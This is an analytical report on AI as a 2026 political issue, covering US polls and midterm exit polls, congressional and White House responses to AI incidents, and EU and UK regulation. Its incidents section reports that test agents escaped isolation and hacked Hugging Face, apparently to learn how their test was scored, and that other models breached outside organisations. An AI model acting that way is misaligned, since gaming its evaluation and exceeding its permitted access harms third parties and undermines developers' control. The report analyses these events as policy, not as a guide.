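The New York Times and Siena poll also asked which party voters trusted more to handle AI. Republicans led by 42 per cent to 40, which is within the margin of error. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, notes that AI was the only issue on which Republicans led, and that Democrats were ahead even on immigration. TechRadar describes the same figures as trust on data centres, but Rothschild is more likely to be right because he compares AI with the other issues in the poll.

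Voters differed by age much more than the overall result suggests. Those aged 18 to 29 preferred Democrats on AI by 32 points, while those aged 45 to 64 preferred Republicans by 15. Men favoured Republicans by 14 points, and women Democrats by 6.

Other polls found a different leader or none. YouGov had Democrats ahead in the same month, while few adults in the October AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage. The format of the question probably explains much of the difference. In the New York Times poll, 82 per cent named a party, but in CNN's exit poll, roughly half of people who had just voted for a Democratic House candidate did not think either party could handle AI better, according to Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*. Many voters will apparently choose a party if a pollster presses them, even if they have little confidence in it.

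AP-NORC found that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but this had not yet given Democrats a clear lead on the issue. Democrats had no single alternative plan, and Rothschild describes them as "all over the map". Their disagreement made a lead harder to establish. Both parties still have a reason to compete for voters on AI, because Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, told NOTUS that it would be "a decisive issue" in the 2028 presidential election.

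### The exit polls of November 2026

In the November 2026 exit polls, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, according to NBC News figures cited in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters, which matches NBC's combined 56 per cent. The two broadcasters' questions are so similar that they probably come from the same survey, so the CBS figure does not independently confirm NBC's.

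The 56 per cent is a poor measure of how many people voted on AI safety, because the question named data centres. Someone worried about electricity bills could call them crucial without having any opinion on frontier AI, and people who fear a rogue model might not think of data centres at all.

Other issues mattered more to voters. On election night, CBS News (2026) reported that roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about the same share said this of the cost of living. In the AP Voter Poll, more than half of voters called corruption crucial and slightly fewer said the same of living costs (Boston 25 News, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026).

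Data centres were not especially important to Democratic voters either. Fewer than 3 in 10 called the issue crucial in CNN's final data, compared with 62 per cent for corruption and 59 per cent for the cost of living. The figure for all voters was 23 per cent, so if the two results are comparable, roughly 15 per cent or more of other voters must also have called it crucial.

A post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal seems to contradict all this. It found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The difference is probably due to the questions, because the exit polls asked voters to rate each subject, while Cygnal's figure appears to count only the main reason for a vote.

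On election night, CBS News wrote that more voters saw AI as harming society than as helping it. Its later article said "most voters" saw more harm than good. The two statements are compatible, because the larger group need not be a majority and the figures changed as results came in. Edwards-Levy (2025) explains in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump* that exit polls combine interviews from before the election with others at polling places, and that pollsters later adjust them to the actual results. CBS's later description is therefore the better guide.

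CNN found that 65 per cent of people who voted for Democratic House candidates expect AI mostly to hurt society. ABC's figure of 57 per cent comes from all adults, including those who did not vote, so the two do not conflict.

### Did AI decide the election?

Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, and CBS News concluded that this opposition benefited the party, but the exit polls do not establish that. Seventy-six per cent of voters opposed a data centre in their community, so opponents were bound to make up much of either party's support. Most Republicans in the poll were also opposed but still voted mainly for Republicans. For those voters, at least, the issue was not important enough to make them change sides.

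Voters may also adopt the issues of a party they already prefer. Suppose a woman in Ohio decides in the spring to vote Democratic because groceries are expensive. Over the summer she hears Democratic candidates attack data centres, and in November she tells an interviewer that data centres were a major factor. She answers honestly, but she would have voted the same way without them. The same weakness affects the August survey that linked opposition to data centres with support for Democrats, which Talking Points Memo republished in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Researchers could learn more by interviewing the same people before and after the campaign to see whether opinions about data centres or party preferences changed first.

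The result also has simpler explanations. About two-thirds of voters told the AP Voter Poll that Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and roughly 8 in 10 of that group backed the Democrat. In CNN's data, 98 per cent of Democratic House voters disapproved of Trump's presidency. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump".

Data centres and the cost of living partly overlap as issues, though. Lori Lodes, president of the environmental group Climate Power, said data centres had "defined affordability" for voters, and rising electricity bills partly support her claim. Where voters blamed data centres for their bills, the issue may have helped Democrats by making their argument about prices more concrete. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters felt more generally that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out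 of their control, but were not angry about any specific thing AI had done.

A small effect could still have changed a close race. Pete Maysmith of the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, says the issue helped Sherrod Brown defeat Senator Jon Husted in Ohio, where Democrats attacked Husted for supporting tax breaks for data centres. Maysmith's group wants politicians to believe this, but the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had also warned before the vote that data centres were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

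### The Republican case for changing course

The results gave Republicans who favour stricter AI rules a new argument. Brendan Steinhauser managed Senator John Cornyn's 2014 campaign and now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group. He said data centres had come to represent voters' fears of losing their jobs to AI, higher energy prices and corruption by "Big Tech oligarchs". If he is right, moving a data centre to another county will not resolve voters' objections.

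An issue that few people vote on can still hurt a party if nearly everyone who cares about it is on the other side. Brent Buchanan, the head of Cygnal, supplied evidence that fits this argument, although his poll put AI last. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Republicans would lose few votes by supporting limits on AI, and might gain some.

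Party leaders drew other conclusions. Trump suggested that Republican voters had disliked some of his candidates for not being loyal enough to him, and Vance blamed the war in Iran. They could also point to Texas, where Greg Abbott and Ken Paxton both turned against unrestricted data centres and lost. Their losses are weak evidence against changing course, because both men switched late, the year was bad for their party, and Abbott's opponent told voters that his pause was "in name only".

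A change in the Republican position might do little for AI safety, because a candidate can satisfy most of these voters by limiting data centres without regulating frontier models. But Democrats need only four Republican senators to end debate on an ordinary bill. Hawley already supports safety rules, so a bill's sponsors could find four votes even if most Republicans in Congress remained opposed.

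## The AI incidents of 2026 and the federal response

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI systems had attacked outside organisations, and an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of human extinction. These events gave Congress a more direct reason to regulate frontier AI than the disputes over data centres had. By early December, Congress had passed no safety law in response, and President Trump had relied on voluntary measures.

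### What became public

In July, AI agents (programs that pursue a task with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

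At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and in September it reported another hacking incident. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned the same month. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quotes his claim that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that he blamed the race to develop self-improving models.

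### The June executive order

Trump's main order on frontier AI came before the attacks. He had planned to sign it on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not want to "get in the way" of the country's lead over China. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the administration had considered mandatory reviews of new models but dropped the idea. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. The version Trump signed on 2 June set the limit at 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

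The order requires federal agencies to devise classified tests of how well models can hack, while developers can choose whether to submit their most capable models for review. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* opens by refusing to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation".

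The order addressed a relevant danger, since the July attack showed how well AI agents could hack. But the attack happened during a company's own testing, and the order provides for government access shortly before a model goes to outside partners. Reviewers might have learned that a model could hack well without checking whether its developer could contain it.

The review process is hard to judge because the White House has kept it largely secret. In August, officials outlined it to a handful of technology companies. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for the details, LaCasse reports, and the non-profit Protect Democracy went to court to obtain them.

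Support for compulsory review predates the attacks, though they gave its supporters a much better example to cite. In 2025, Senator Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill, also backed by Marsha Blackburn, that would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI systems. When Trump signed the order, Hawley said he would go further and require review by law.

### The Senate bill

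OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, about eight weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that Congress should prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection" and pass a law before it adjourned. He also supported global standards even if they slowed the development of more capable models. The appeal did not commit OpenAI to anything enforceable, and the company's president was still a major donor to a political network seeking light regulation. But the appeal made it harder for opponents of a bill to claim that the industry could not tolerate one.

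The next day Gold reported that the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was working on a safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Senate majority leader John Thune. Her sources thought it was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027, and that the senators might introduce it within a week. LaCasse writes that Coxon's resignation largely motivated the bill. But Gold described the bill as already "in the works", with companies already commenting on a draft, so the resignation probably only hastened it.

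Early reports of the draft suggested a fairly strong law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a power to stop unsafe models and a "duty of care", which would legally require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof of those steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). The draft would also have required developers of the most powerful models to assess and report serious risks, according to *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (KFGO, 2026).

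Unlike the June order, this bill would have bound developers, but it may not have covered an attack like the one at Hugging Face in July. Cruz described its purpose as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", and that attack involved neither. A broad duty of care might still have required OpenAI to isolate its agents properly, but a company could have met a narrow one by guarding against biological weapons and still let its agents break into another firm's computers.

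The bill lost momentum within weeks. On 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the election as "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to propose a one-issue bill requiring a "kill switch" controlled by the companies. He would ask the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. He thought a wider AI bill was impossible before the election and unlikely in the "lame duck" session between the election and January. A kill switch was still a proposal in December.

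On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that their talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said the senators had no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session. The bill had apparently not been introduced by early December. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) does not include it among the frontier-safety bills it reviews, and Cruz was by then talking about finding common ground in the next Congress.

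The draft would have overridden state AI laws, which is probably one reason for the deadlock. Since 2025, Democrats had resisted accepting such an override in exchange for federal rules. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, an Associated Press article published by WPXI, reported that the two parties still disagreed about this in December. The attacks had made federal safety duties more attractive to many senators but had not changed what each side wanted for the states.

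### Trump and the White House Accord

Trump made the senators' task harder. By 14 September he had rejected new guardrails, and Axios reported his view that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. Republicans who supported the Senate bill would therefore have been voting, weeks before an election, for a law that their own president might veto.

His alternative was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. (He had also signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence".) The companies agreed to set up internal teams to monitor their systems' capabilities, hire independent auditors and have a board committee oversee the reports, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal*.

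The accord is a voluntary pledge that no court or agency can enforce, though Trump called it "morally binding". It is weaker in this respect than California's SB 53, which the state can enforce with fines. Audits could still help, since an outsider who examined OpenAI's test environment before July might have noticed that the agents could get out. But published summaries of the accord mention no duty to tell the government, or an organisation under attack, when something goes wrong.

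On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The appointment made one official responsible for the subject but did not give him the power to impose safety rules on private companies, which would require a law.

### What Congress says it will do

Congress responded first with investigations. Hawley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a planned Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and asked him to answer 16 questions by 1 October. He called the company's conduct "reckless". House Democratic committee leaders later asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Companies can refuse such a request, but from January Democratic chairs will be able to issue subpoenas,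 which are much harder to ignore.

House members also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems fail. An Associated Press article carried by WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, attributes the launch to three Democrats, but Lau and colleagues list a Texas Republican, Nathaniel Moran, among the caucus's three leaders.

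Democrats have not agreed on who should write the main bill. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee, a temporary panel devoted to AI, and withheld his vote for party leader while he asked the two candidates for a "day one plan". Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer, responded by proposing mandatory independent evaluation of leading developers, liability for harm and a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Cruz said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense". In the House, some incoming Democratic chairs lobbied against a similar panel because they wanted to protect their own committees' powers.

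Schumer won the vote on 1 December. His spokeswoman had promised that he would make AI "a top priority" and deliver comprehensive legislation, but he had not said where he stood on a joint committee. At his press conference after the vote, he spoke mainly about the cost of living and corruption. *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader*, by Shutt and Figueroa, lists health care, food aid, tariffs and the war in its summary of the party's early agenda, but not AI.

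Individual members have made more specific proposals. Most of those below come from Crowell & Moring's review, and the last column describes how each might have applied to the Hugging Face attack.

| Proposal | Main provisions | Bearing on the July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Framework by Maria Cantwell (Democrat) | Federal safety standards, independent audits before release, prompt reports of incidents such as losing control of agents | OpenAI would have had to report it, but audits before release might have come too late |
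| AI Agent Accountability Act, by Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) | Makes developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking | Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI |
| CLAIM Act, by Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Makes developers liable when an AI system does harm through acts that would be unlawful for a person | Hugging Face could probably have sued OpenAI |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, by Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) | Federal standards for organisations that use AI agents, with several layers of security | Might have led to better isolation, if OpenAI had followed the standards |
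| AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Requires a means of shutting systems down, and lets the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Little use before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Risk tests, outside evaluation, incident reports, and a power for the Commerce Department to ask a judge to block a model | OpenAI would probably have had to report it, but a judge could have blocked the model only if it threatened far greater harm |

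Cantwell's framework deserves particular attention because she is likely to succeed Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. The liability bills would compensate victims and give developers a financial reason to contain their agents, without requiring officials to predict how the next failure will happen.

Anthropic privately sent its draft bill to members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department could seek to block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend models. The bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting and outside evaluation, so safety advocates would need to compare it with the rules it would replace.

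### Extinction warnings and the incident reports

Politicians discussed the attacks in far more dramatic terms than the investigators did. Bernie Sanders called AI an "unprecedented threat" and a national emergency in a December speech, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Associated Press that building superintelligence was comparable to Russian roulette. Coxon's warning described what people in the industry believe, but it is not itself evidence that they are right. The same applies to the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is a one in four chance AI's future goes "really, really badly".

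The incident reports established only that agents had escaped the limits of a test, that many of them had acted together, and that the developer had taken days to connect them to the damage. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the laboratories had disclosed involved widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. METR did not conclude that the agents wanted to hurt anyone. The attack supports one step in the argument about extinction, because a company that cannot contain today's agents may struggle to contain more capable ones. It doesn't establish that more capable agents are coming by 2030 or that they would kill people.

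Independent evaluation and rapid incident reports, which were among the demands that followed, would still address failures that occurred. An advocate can support both without expecting AI to cause human extinction. Wider public alarm probably made more politicians willing to propose them.

The kill switch is a more doubtful remedy, although it is easy to explain and politicians in both parties like it. In July, OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking anyone, so a shutdown button would have helped only after somebody noticed. To be useful against this kind of attack, a kill-switch law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents.

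Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and suspend work on advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. Executives who broke the law could spend decades in prison. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation and the ability to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. The July agents met the first criterion. If a model needed to meet only one, the ban could cover existing systems and be far more restrictive than its title suggests.

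A ban is a reasonable response to the fear that superintelligence could end humanity, but a poor response to a badly isolated test, because it would treat careful and careless developers alike, much as a local ban on data centres does.

Some critics on the left thought the alarm was a mistake. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws. They suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI, which are spending heavily, may have financial reasons for wanting a slowdown. That possibility justifies examining the companies' proposals closely, but it does not account for the attack on Hugging Face, which the victim was the first to disclose. Existing laws may allow a victim to sue or prosecutors to act after a break-in. They are less likely to make a company report an agent that escaped without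 doing much damage, although regulators could learn from such cases with the least harm.

### An opening for agreement, or for announcements

There is good evidence that the shock brought the parties closer together. The Republican majority leader joined negotiations on binding rules, and two of the largest developers asked for a federal law. By mid-November the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. Nat Purser, whose research institute supports mandatory audits of frontier developers, told the Associated Press that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress, which she credited to public interest and pressure from new state laws.

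But the same attention rewarded politicians for acting alone. Around the time the Klobuchar bill became public, Representative Ro Khanna posted a five-step plan with criminal penalties, Sanders prepared his ban and Kennedy promoted his kill switch. None of them needed a colleague's consent to do this. Klobuchar and Cruz had to agree on the details, and a deal before the election would have required both parties to share the credit and explain their concessions to voters.

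The election only partly explains why the talks produced no bill, since they produced none in the following month either. By then Democrats had won both chambers and could expect better terms in January. Lack of time does not fully explain it either. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Senators could work across party lines in the lame-duck session when a bill was ready and its benefits were easy to explain to voters.

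Lau and colleagues report that a November scandal over Nvidia and suspected Chinese espionage strengthened a push, backed by the House leaders of both parties, to add limits on AI chip exports to the annual defence bill. The limits had not become law by 1 December, but they had two advantages over the Klobuchar bill. Members had already introduced several versions, and Congress had to pass the defence bill anyway. Sudden events seem to help legislation most when legislators already have a text they can attach to another bill.

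Earlier experience gives little reason to expect public attention alone to produce legislation. After ChatGPT made AI a national subject, Schumer held nine closed-door forums on it in 2023. A report the following year recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years, partly on safeguards. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data then failed despite support from both parties. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that the secrecy contributed to this failure because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals well enough to push for them. They want public hearings and a timetable in 2027. Schumer, however, blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and open hearings would not have removed that obstacle.

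Trump can still veto whatever the new Congress passes. He has said he expects to reject Democratic bills for about a month and then start asking for changes in return for his signature. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology advises Democrats to build on the framework the White House published in March, which covered children, electricity costs and intellectual property. A bill on those subjects would be easier for Trump to sign, but Democrats would have to add the testing and incident-reporting requirements that the July attack made relevant.

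## AI rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union already had a law regulating frontier AI while Congress was arguing over whether to regulate it. In 2026 the EU postponed other parts of that law. The United Kingdom had promised a law on frontier AI but had not introduced one. AI seems to have mattered less in European elections than in American ones, so the EU and the UK provide a rough test of how AI policy develops when politicians have less reason to compete over it.

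### Is AI a smaller election issue in Europe?

The evidence that AI matters less in European elections is mostly indirect. Before winning the 2024 British election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. But the outgoing Conservative government had set up a public institute to test such models, so the two main parties did not offer voters opposite positions on AI safety. In the European Parliament, most members of every political group except The Left voted for the AI Act in March 2024.

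These facts show that the parties were not far apart, but voters may still have paid attention. Campaigning was also likely to be lighter in 2026 because there was no British general election or European Parliament election that year.

### What people in seven countries want

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the United States. On average, respondents in every country agreed that AI needs regulation. Support was highest in China, the UK and the United States, and somewhat lower in Germany.

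The researchers then showed each person nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation. Its authors were either governments or technology firms, and it applied either nationally or internationally. Because the researchers varied these features at random, they could estimate how much each one influenced people's choices.

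People chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. They also preferred government rules to company rules and international rules to national ones, but only about a quarter as strongly. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the United States. Respondents in all three countries also favoured government authority. British and German respondents favoured international rules, while Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

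Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology made no difference to people's general support for regulation or to the kind they preferred, although they had expected people on the left to favour government regulation more. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally cared more about safety.

This result does not rule out a division between parties, because the survey measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, and did not use party support. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews from June 2023 with 1,506 people in Germany, grouped by how they intended to vote. It found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the planned EU rules were adequate.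 So German voters may have divided over AI by party even if their views on the economy did not predict their views on AI.

The seven-country survey is also limited as evidence about frontier AI. Its questions covered work, policing and war, and its proposals did not mention drawbacks such as higher prices or slower access to new products. The answers do not show how many people would change their vote over AI.

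### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software used in hiring, education and policing. Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, must document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. By default, these include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

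The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. A spokesman for the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU laws, said enforcement would start in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). Most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

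### Who lobbied for delay

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens, Philips, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. Kroet reports that they wanted the pause to cover the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Among governments, Poland had suggested a possible pause in June, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

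American technology companies made similar requests. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, quotes Meta calling for a pause in implementation and enforcement. The trade groups CCIA and DigitalEurope wanted the duties to start at least 12 months after the publication of technical standards or guidance. The campaign groups also say that the Trump administration supported the push for delay.

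The European Commission at first refused to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but on 19 November 2025 it proposed doing so as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology laws. More than 130 civil-society groups and trade unions opposed reopening these laws, according to Transparency International EU's *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*.

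The technology industry could afford a long campaign. It spends €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023, and employs about 890 full-time lobbyists, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. These figures cover all technology policy, not only AI. The campaign groups showed that much of the Commission's proposal matched the companies' requests, but this does not prove that American companies caused the delay, because European manufacturers and governments also asked for it.

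There was also a practical case for waiting, because companies were supposed to use technical standards to show that their high-risk systems complied, and those standards were not ready. This justified moving a deadline, but not the permanent exemptions that German industry also wanted. Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised to free industrial AI from what he called a "regulatory straightjacket". Member states refused in April to weaken the rules on industrial AI, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026), while Parliament pushed to remove more products from the act's direct scope.

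### What the Omnibus changed

Negotiators reached a compromise on 7 May 2026. Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that machinery would follow its own safety law where that law overlapped with the AI Act, while medical devices and toys would stay under the AI Act for the time being. The Omnibus delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Systems built into products as safety components have until 2 August 2028 to comply.

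Other changes made the law stricter than the Commission had proposed. The Commission had wanted to drop the duty to register AI systems in a public database when companies themselves judged the systems not to be high-risk, but negotiators restored it. They also banned AI tools that make sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent.

The Omnibus did not give companies the pause they had wanted in the rules for general-purpose models. It gave the AI Office, part of the Commission, more responsibility for enforcing the rules on some general-purpose systems. Safety advocates concerned mainly with frontier AI therefore lost little. The people who lost out were those, such as job applicants, who would wait longer for protection from faulty hiring software.

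Both sides exaggerated what the delay would do. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who helped lead the negotiations for Parliament, said "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". But the press release that quotes her, the European Parliament's *AI Act*, states that most of the act's provisions would start to apply on 2 August 2026. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl warned that companies could release risky systems for more than a year "without any safeguards", although EU laws on privacy, discrimination and product safety still applied. The industry did not get everything it wanted, and the trade group CCIA called the postponement the "bare minimum".

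### How the party groups voted

Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The table compares that vote with the one on the original act, using figures from HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* and *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The groups are listed roughly from left to right, and the percentages leave out absent members. An election in June 2024 changed Parliament's membership between the two votes.

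| Group | For the AI Act, 2024 | For the Omnibus, 2026 | Abstained, 2026 | Against, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 14% | 20% | 5% | 76% |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 91% | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| Socialists and Democrats | 99% | 88% | 9% | 3% |
| Renew Europe (liberals) | 90% | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 97% | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 64% | 17% | 83% | 0% |
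| Identity and Democracy (dissolved 2024) | 77% | – | – | – |
| Patriots for Europe (formed 2024) | – | 26% | 66% | 8% |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (formed 2024) | – | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The three groups furthest to the right supplied 135 of the 174 abstentions. They thought the Omnibus did too little to simplify the rules, according to Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Greens and The Left complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the act at all, but most Greens voted for the result. The parties disagreed along left-right lines about how far to loosen the law, but unlike in Congress, a large group of centre-left, liberal and centre-right members could still pass a compromise.

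Most members of the right-wing groups did not vote for the final law, though many had probably supported an earlier version. In March, Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Meta had also worked hard to win the right-wing groups over. The campaign groups counted 38 meetings between the company and these groups' members by January 2026, compared with one meeting with a far-right member in the whole previous parliamentary term.

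### Did low attention help to weaken the act?

The Omnibus seems to have attracted little public attention. Before the March vote, *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) described it as moving through Parliament on a fast track, without debate and with few amendments. Cremaschi and colleagues cite research suggesting that few people know much about laws such as the AI Act. The fast track is weak evidence of low public attention, because parliaments often hurry through technical bills that have wide support, and members did debate the final text in June.

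The ban on sexual images is the best evidence that public attention affected the law. It followed a public scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok, which people had used to "undress" others in photographs. Legislators tightened the law on these images but gave companies more time to comply with the rules on hiring software and other high-risk systems, which had caused no comparable scandal that year. This contrast fits the theory that businesses have more influence over issues few voters follow. The ban's popularity may also have helped the delay to pass, because members who disliked the delay had to vote on both together.

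Unfinished standards also contributed to the delay, and probably mattered more than low public attention. Without a new law, the high-risk duties would have begun before the standards were ready. The National Law Review reported that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Greater public attention might not have saved the original date, since Colorado weakened its AI Act in 2026 even though AI was becoming a campaign issue across the United States.

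### The missing British bill

The British government has repeatedly postponed its promised frontier AI bill. In October 2025 Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights took evidence for *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). A witness said that ministers had delayed the consultation on the bill, reportedly until the new year. According to the transcript, the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the witness expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT.

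There was still no bill a year later, and the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update*, published on 7 September 2026, did not list one. A week later the Joint Committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI but none that deals only with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). Regulators had told the committee in February that legal powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation.

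Labour promised a bill covering a few frontier developers, while the committee proposed a comprehensive one because it was worried about human rights wherever people use AI. That bill could protect people denied a benefit by faulty software, yet leave out safety tests for frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests such models, but only if developers agree.

Some of the pressure for a comprehensive bill came from the right. Lord Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, called for one in February 2026 and raised it again in a debate on 4 June (Hansard, 2026). *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, describing the government's approach as "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". Lundgren and Tallberg's results for Britain support that judgement in general terms, but they do not show whether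 the public wanted the narrow or the comprehensive bill.

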